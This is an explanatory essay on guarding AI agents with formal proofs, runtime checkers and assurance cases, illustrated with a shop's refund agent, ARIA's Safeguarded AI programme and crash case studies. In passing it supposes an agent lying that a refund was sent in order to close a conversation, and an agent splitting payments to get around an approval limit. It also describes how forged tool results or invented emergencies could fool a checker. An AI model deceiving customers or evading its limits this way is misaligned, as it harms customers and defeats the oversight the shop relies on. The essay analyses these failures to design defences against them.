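Evidence from 2026 favours the reply when it comes to proofs and simple translation. Claude proved properties of 123 software libraries, and AI models that once solved a quarter of Planetarium's tasks now solve nearly all of them. There is much less evidence that AI can produce accurate models of physical or social systems, which was Dickson's main worry.

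A correct proof may still describe a different machine from the one in front of us, for example if someone has added a backdoor. The reply suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system. These methods also depend on untampered hardware, so the hardware becomes part of the trusted base.

### What became of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started the Safeguarded AI programme, directed by David Dalrymple, to put these ideas into practice. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the original plan of early 2024 was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. This would build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verifiable "gatekeeper", which would check the AI's outputs before they took effect.

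The plan changed in November 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models had improved faster than he expected. The programme had intended to pay a team, chosen by competition, to develop specialised AI that could use its verification tools. He now thought that general models would soon have many of the necessary abilities, and that he would probably not have selected any of the applicants. ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed.

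Nora Ammann, the programme's director by May 2026, set out its new aims in a second thesis. ARIA had moved the £18 million meant for specialised AI into open-source tools for modelling and proof. She wrote that the programme had also changed because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would now try to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

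Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. One precedent is HACMS, an American military research programme whose verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. That work took a lot of human effort, which ARIA hopes AI can now reduce. If the tools work, Ammann wants to extend them to areas such as energy, transport and medical devices before the programme ends in late 2027.

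Neither of ARIA's reasons for the change of course was a technical failure, so the change isn't evidence that gatekeepers don't work. But the programme has given up its plan to build a consensus around them. It has also moved closer to what the critics accept. Dickson's objections are mainly about the physical world, while a firewall is software, and Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to build verified software, although he doesn't think it can replace other work on AI safety.

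Specifications and models remain central to the programme. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them. ARIA is therefore funding tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It also supports research on how the people affected by a system could help decide which risks are acceptable.

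## The arguments for each placement

Each of the four places for logic supports a different claim about refunds. In the table, the four-plan BDI agent is the example of logic in the agent's own reasoning, a network with a rule layer is the example of logic in the learned model, and the one-bit program is the runtime checker. The designer's proof covers the network and the one-bit program together, because nobody can yet prove that a large network alone follows the refund rule.

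| Place for the rule | Exact statement guaranteed | Trusted base | If an assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning | Whenever the agent pays, it believes the customer is verified | The plans, the software that runs them, the model checker | A false belief leads to a refund, and the stored data show which belief it was |
| The learned model | The network never outputs "refund" together with "unverified" | The formula and the layer's code | The network marks a stranger as verified and pays, with no sign of an error |
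| A runtime checker | No refund call passes the checker before the identity tool reports success | The checker's code and the channel for the tool's results | A forged result opens the gate, and the checker's log looks normal |
| The designer's proof | In every trace the environment model allows, no refund comes before a successful check | The environment model, the match between the proved program and the running one, the proof checker | The theorem stays true but no longer describes the shop |

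In every row, the shop also needs an accurate identity tool to conclude that no stranger collects a refund. If it only trains the network on the policy, without a rule layer, it can measure the violation rate but can't guarantee compliance.

### Independence

The argument for an external checker has three premises:

1. Nobody can predict what a large network will do for every input.
2. A checker can withhold any forbidden action, whatever the network does.
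3. The checker is an ordinary program that engineers can verify.

If these assumptions are true, the guarantee holds whatever the network does, so the network is not part of the trusted base. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that engineers should treat AI components as untrusted black boxes and guard them from outside. They consider aligning an opaque model intractable.

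The third premise is doubtful when the checker has to interpret the world. *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) describes the difficulty for self-driving cars. A monitor that checks a planned route needs the positions of the other road users. If conventional software could work these out accurately, the car wouldn't need a learned perception system. If it can't, the monitor must either raise false alarms or use machine learning itself, which puts a neural network back into the trusted base.

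In the fatal Uber crash in Arizona in 2018, the car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her, for example from "vehicle" to "other" to "bicycle", and each change discarded the history of her movements, so it never predicted her path. Even a perfectly verified monitor could have approved the car's route if it relied on the same predictions.

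This objection doesn't affect the refund rule, because a program can read the identity tool's record without a network. Ordinary software can also check some outputs that only AI can produce, such as long proofs. But Bloomfield and Rushby accept that for general-purpose language-model agents, correctness is hard to specify and checking will probably require more AI. The argument works best for rules about records and measured quantities.

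### Reasons

Suppose the agent tells Ana "Your refund has been sent" when no money has left the shop. If the payment tool wrongly reported success, this is an honest mistake. If the tool reported a failure and the agent wrote the sentence to end the conversation, it deceived her. The argument for looking inside the agent is as follows:

1. To deceive people is to try to make them believe something one does not believe oneself.
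2. The same message can be a deception or an honest mistake.
3. A checker that reads only the agent's actions gets the same input in both cases.

So no such checker can enforce exactly the duty not to deceive. But designers can enforce a stricter rule that doesn't mention belief: the agent may say a refund has been sent only if the payment record shows one. This blocks both lies and mistakes, which the shop wants to prevent.

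The stricter rule does not cover true but misleading statements. The agent might correctly tell Ana that it can't refund her PayPal account, but leave out that it could refund her card. Whether this is deception depends on why the agent left that out, and the reason isn't in any payment record.

For a BDI agent, part of the duty has a formula. If the trace includes beliefs as well as actions, then

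G(tell(P) → B P)

means that the agent never asserts anything it doesn't believe, and a model checker can test this. For a language model, nobody has identified a component that reliably plays the role of B P, and its written reasoning may not reflect what influenced its answer. The argument therefore establishes that some duties concern the agent's inner states, but only an agent with explicit beliefs turns this into a guarantee. For language models the evidence comes from tests, such as OpenAI's measurements of covert actions.

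### Achievement

A checker can withhold an action, delay it or insert one that its designers chose beforehand. Serving a customer well requires finding a good action among many permitted ones, and that competence must come from the agent. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a monitor that detects weak brakes but can't decide on its own whether the car should brake earlier, stop or keep to less hazardous conditions.

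But external checks have sometimes raised success rates, as they did in Agent-C. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) reports a more extreme case from a small pilot study, which tested a language model with 8 billion parameters on questions that required a chain of four facts. Two versions of the agent without external checks never produced an answer, because every run hit a step or token limit. A version with checks answered eight of ten questions and declined the other two. Most of the corrections came from simple program tests, such as whether the answer appears in the retrieved text. The study had only 47 runs on five test items, and its design doesn't separate the effect of these tests from that of other changes to the agent's control loop.

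Even so, the answers came from the model. Suppose each attempt has an independent probability q of success and the checker recognises a success. After k attempts, the agent has succeeded with probability

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q = 0.3, three attempts give about a 66% chance of success, but with q = 0 the chance stays at zero however many attempts the checker allows. A checker can make an unreliable agent more reliable only if the agent sometimes succeeds and the checker can detect when it has.

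An exception is when the designers already know how to reach the goal. A shield can steer a robot to its charger because someone has worked out which actions lead there, but nobody has done this for every request a customer might make.

### Unforeseen cases

Suppose a customer dies and his daughter returns a kettle he had just bought. She can't pass an identity check as her father, so the one-bit program will never release the money. An agent that understood the purpose of the rule, which is to keep refunds from people who aren't entitled to them, could ask for proof that she is handling his estate and refer her to staff.

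The general argument is that rules cover only the circumstances their writers thought of, and others will arise. Leahy and colleagues point out that designers can't model aspects of the environment they don't know about. We expect people to act reasonably in such cases, but it is very difficult to turn "reasonable" into a list of requirements. An agent that understands why a rule exists may handle cases that the list leaves out.

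But the one-bit program does cover the daughter's case in one respect, because it sends no money to an unverified person. A rule of the form "never, unless" applies even to situations nobody foresaw, even if the result is unhelpful. Nobody can prove that the agent has understood the rule's purpose, and a fraudster can invent a dead father to persuade it.

The shop can get some of each benefit by limiting what the agent's judgement controls. The agent decides what to ask and whom to involve, while the checker holds the money until a member of staff approves the payment. This works here because a delay does little harm.

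### A breach made of permitted steps

Suppose the agent may refund up to $100 without a manager's approval. A customer returns a $270 coffee machine, and the agent pays three refunds of $90. Each refund is within the limit, but together they return $270 without the approval that the limit was meant to require.

A checker that examines each call separately would allow two $90 refunds on the same order, even if the order's limit without approval is $100. To prevent this, the checker can store the total s already paid on the order without approval and require s + a ≤ 100 for a new refund of a dollars. It then blocks the second refund, since 90 + 90 = 180. The designers must still decide which payments to add together, because a customer might spread claims over several orders or accounts.

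Proofs about software have a similar gap. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a list library. One function adds an item, and its proof establishes only that the result is a list, without limiting its length. Another function counts the items and requires the list to be short enough for the count to fit in memory. Both proofs are correct, but a program that adds an item and then counts the items may still break that requirement.

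Their remedy is to prove more about each function and write a "protocol" that describes which sequences of calls are permitted and what each call must leave in place for the next. They used language models to write the specifications and proofs, and established memory safety for 259 functions under stated assumptions. A shop could write a similar protocol for the permitted sequences of refunds and account changes.

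An agent that understood the $100 limit might notice an evasion no one had thought to forbid. But if a fraudster uses three separate conversations, each copy of the agent may have information about only one payment. The shop wants to stop the payments whether or not the agent meant to evade the limit. This case mainly favours a designer who analyses whole sequences and a checker that keeps a record of them. The argument from independence still holds, but only for the property the designers chose to enforce.

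### An emergency in which the rule causes harm

An independent monitor protects people from a faulty network, but it can also block a correct one, because the network can't overrule it. In an example from Jha and colleagues, a self-driving car moves over to give a cyclist more room, and a separate lane-keeping monitor steers it back towards the cyclist. Bloomfield and Rushby add in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) that automatic emergency braking can cause a rear-end collision. In both cases, the monitor is working as designed.

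The Boeing 737 MAX is a real case, though its software contained no learned component. *Assurance cases*, an overview page by John Rushby of the research institute SRI, describes MCAS, a function that pushed the aircraft's nose down to satisfy a certification rule about handling. Boeing at first intended MCAS to act only when both the angle of the airflow and the g-forces passed a limit, but later dropped the g-force condition, so one faulty sensor could trigger it in routine flight. This seems to have happened in two fatal crashes. As far as Rushby knows, the software behaved correctly according to its requirements, so proving that it met them would not have prevented the crashes.

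The argument from unforeseen cases supports letting the agent override its rules in an emergency. But then anyone who convinces the agent that there is an emergency can get the rule waived. Suppose the shop lets its agent waive the identity check for customers who urgently need money for medicine. In one year, the agent receives 10 genuine claims of this kind and 1,000 invented ones. If it accepts 90% of the genuine claims and 1% of the invented ones, it helps 9 customers and pays 10 fraudsters. This might be acceptable for small refunds, but fraudsters would soon learn which stories work.

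For a car, which can't wait for staff approval, Bloomfield and Rushby propose a further layer between the main system and the emergency brake. Suppose the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The emergency system would brake hard at the last moment. An intermediate system, with its own simpler model of the surroundings, could treat the object as possibly dangerous and change lanes earlier. Engineers can't fully assure this system because it uses machine learning, but it is meant only to make emergency braking rarer.

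### No single scale of strength

A guarantee has a property, a degree of certainty and a set of assumptions. It is clearly stronger than another if its property implies the other's, it is at least as certain, and it needs no assumption that the other doesn't. Some pairs of guarantees can't be ranked this way. For example, the one-bit program's guarantee is certain but covers a single rule. Tests of a trained agent can also cover honesty and helpfulness, but with less certainty and the extra assumption that future customers resemble the test cases.

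Safety engineers are familiar with the trade-off between the strength of a claimed property and certainty that it holds. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the claim that a system poses no cyber risk with the claim that the probability of a given amount of harm is below some limit. A developer may have more confidence in the second claim because it is weaker.

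Which is better can depend on what happens if the claim is false. Compare these two claims about the shop's agent:

- The violation rate is at most 0.1%, with 90% confidence.
- The violation rate is at most 1%, with 99% confidence.

If a false claim could mean that every conversation breaks the rule, the worst-case chance of a violation is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1, or about 10%, for the stricter claim and 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1, or about 2%, for the looser one, so the looser claim is more reassuring. But if another control keeps the rate below 5% even when the claim is false, the figures become about 0.6% and 1.0%, and the stricter claim is better. A shop can't choose between guarantees without considering the last column of the table at the start of this section.

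### Combining placements in an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system has some property, such as safety, together with the evidence for it. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets out a strict way to build one. The argument is a tree with the main claim at the top and evidence at the bottom. As far as possible, each step should be deductive, meaning that the parent claim must be true if the claims below it are. This often requires a side claim, for example that a list of dangers is complete.

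For the refund agent, the main claim might be that an impostor's request succeeds less than 0.5% of the time. It could rest on these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Who or what supplies the logic |
|---|---|---|
| The one-bit program releases a refund only when v is 1 | Machine-checked proof | The designer and the runtime checker |
| v becomes 1 only after the identity tool reports success | Proof about the surrounding code | The designer |
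| Money leaves only through this program | Review of the payment systems, hourly comparison of totals | A runtime monitor |
| The identity tool accepts under 0.5% of impostors | Attempts by paid testers | None |
| Side claim: there is no other way for an impostor to succeed | Solver's search through sequences of tool calls, outside review | The designer |

None of these claims is about the language model. The model matters for a separate claim, that the agent serves legitimate customers well. The evidence for that claim comes mainly from tests.

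A formal proof is therefore one item of evidence among several. As SRI's overview points out, the rest of the case must justify the specification and the model. It must also show that the shop runs the version engineers verified and that the verification tools are sound.

Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether evidence would look different if the claim were false. One measure they recommend for the weight of evidence e for a claim c is

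(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

Suppose the refund monitor reports no violations all year. It would report the same whether or not impostors had fooled the identity tool, so both probabilities are 1 and the weight is zero. Now suppose 600 attempts by testers all fail. If the tool accepts 0.1% of impostors, the chance of this is about 55%. If it accepts 0.5%, the chance is about 5%. As evidence for the lower rate against the higher one, the tests have a weight of about 0.83. (Bloomfield and Rushby usually recommend rough judgements instead of exact numbers, but the question is the same.)

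They call a reason to doubt the case a defeater. The forgotten web form is one, because it contradicts the claim that money leaves only through the program. Another would be that the testers had tried last year's version of the identity tool. Reviewers should search for defeaters and record how they dealt with each one. The case is good enough when no remaining credible doubt would change the conclusion and the people responsible have knowingly accepted any smaller doubts.

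Small doubts about individual claims add up. If the five claims in the table are independent and the shop is 95% confident in each, it can be only 77% confident in the main claim. Barrett and colleagues examined part of a case arguing that an AI system can't help much with cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in its conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each of its seven parts, which they expected to be very hard to achieve.

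Prior assurance also makes experience more informative. According to SRI's overview, if engineers are 90% confident from their analysis that a system has no faults, and it then works m times without failure, they can be reasonably confident that it will work another 10m times. Without the analysis, they could barely expect another m.

### When the evidence comes from a learned model

The identity tool gives the refund program a simple answer, but a self-driving car has to build a model of its surroundings from sensor data. The model-centred assurance of Jha and colleagues divides the argument that such a car is safe into two parts. Engineers first show that the car's actions are safe if its model is accurate, and a conventional monitor can check this. They then have to show that the model is accurate enough that any action that is safe in the model is also safe in reality.

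In this design, the car uses its model to predict each sensor's next reading. A small prediction error suggests that the model matches the world. A large one is a "surprise", which a slower reasoning component tries to explain. For example, if a camera detects a bicycle where the model has a van, the component might apply the rule that bicycles are not allowed on the motorway and infer that the van has a picture of a bicycle on the back. The runtime check, the learned perception and the symbolic reasoning thus support different parts of the same assurance case.

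Small prediction errors can be misleading. If the perception system can't detect red cars, the model neither contains nor predicts any, and the perception system reports none, so there is no surprise until a collision. Jha and colleagues rely on simulated tests to rule out such faults before deployment. They present a design and outline the safety argument, but report no experiments.

### Should the safety argument itself be formal?

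A large assurance case may contain mistakes in its logic as well as in its evidence. Rushby (2010), in *Formalism in Safety Cases*, proposes writing the argument in a formal language so that a theorem prover can check it. He doubts that a human reader would notice a small change that stopped a long, sound argument from working. People would still judge the evidence. For example, a reviewer satisfied with the hazard report would add that judgement as an axiom, and the prover could then derive that the system has exactly the hazards the report lists.

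Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, surveyed 20 papers that proposed some formalisation and found no substantial evidence that it helps. An earlier review of three real safety arguments had found 45 instances of faulty reasoning, such as ambiguous wording and missing evidence. None was purely an error of logical form. Graydon's example is a program that "proves" the Desert Bank is next to a river, because banks are next to rivers. A shop could make the same mistake if "verified" meant "has a working email address" in the identity tool's manual and "is the account holder" in the refund policy.

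Formal notation also excludes readers. Rushby acknowledges in *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation* that an assurance case has two purposes, reasoning and communication. Managers and mechanical engineers may need to follow the argument years later, when someone wants to change the system.

The two sides partly agree. Rushby wants people to judge the evidence, and he accepts that only experiments can show whether formalising the rest of the safety argument is worthwhile. Graydon doesn't object to proofs about programs. In Li and colleagues' work, a machine likewise checks the proofs about the code, and people judge whether the specifications express the requirements. The human review took an estimated 10 minutes to 8 hours per case. In one cryptographic module, a reviewer's question about a restriction on the order of calls led to the discovery of a real memory error. This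 supports making specifications precise enough to question, but it doesn't show that the whole safety argument should be in logic.

### Two checks with a shared assumption

As with two identity checks that use the same phone, we can't simply multiply the failure rates of checks that share an assumption. Suppose two checks rely on an assumption that is false with probability a, in which case both fail. If it is true, each fails independently with probability q. The chance that both fail is

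a + (1 − a)q²

With a and q both at 1%, both checks fail about 1.01% of the time. Each check on its own fails about 1.99% of the time, so multiplying the two rates would give 0.04%, about 1/25 of the correct figure. Even a hundred more checks that rely on the same assumption could not bring the figure below 1%. For the shop, the assumption could be that the identity record is accurate. If the record is wrong, a gate, a rule layer and a BDI agent that read it would all pay the same impostor.

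Different methods do not ensure independence either. Jha and colleagues warn that several networks working together may fail on the same inputs, though they think different kinds of sensor are more likely to fail separately. Bloomfield and Rushby say there is little doubt that diverse components generally make a system more reliable, but that the benefit is hard to estimate in any particular case.

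Multiplication is valid in one useful situation. Rushby explains Bev Littlewood's idea that a program simple enough to verify may be perfect, meaning that it never fails. Engineers can then estimate the probability that it is imperfect. If the program backs up a complex system, the chance that both fail on a given occasion is at most the complex system's failure rate multiplied by this probability. For example, if a language model wrongly calls for a refund in 1% of conversations and there is a 2% chance that the one-bit program has any fault, the combined figure is at most 0.02%. The 2% must cover anything that could make the program release the wrong refund, including a false identity record. If engineers count only errors in the program's code, the combined figure will be too low.
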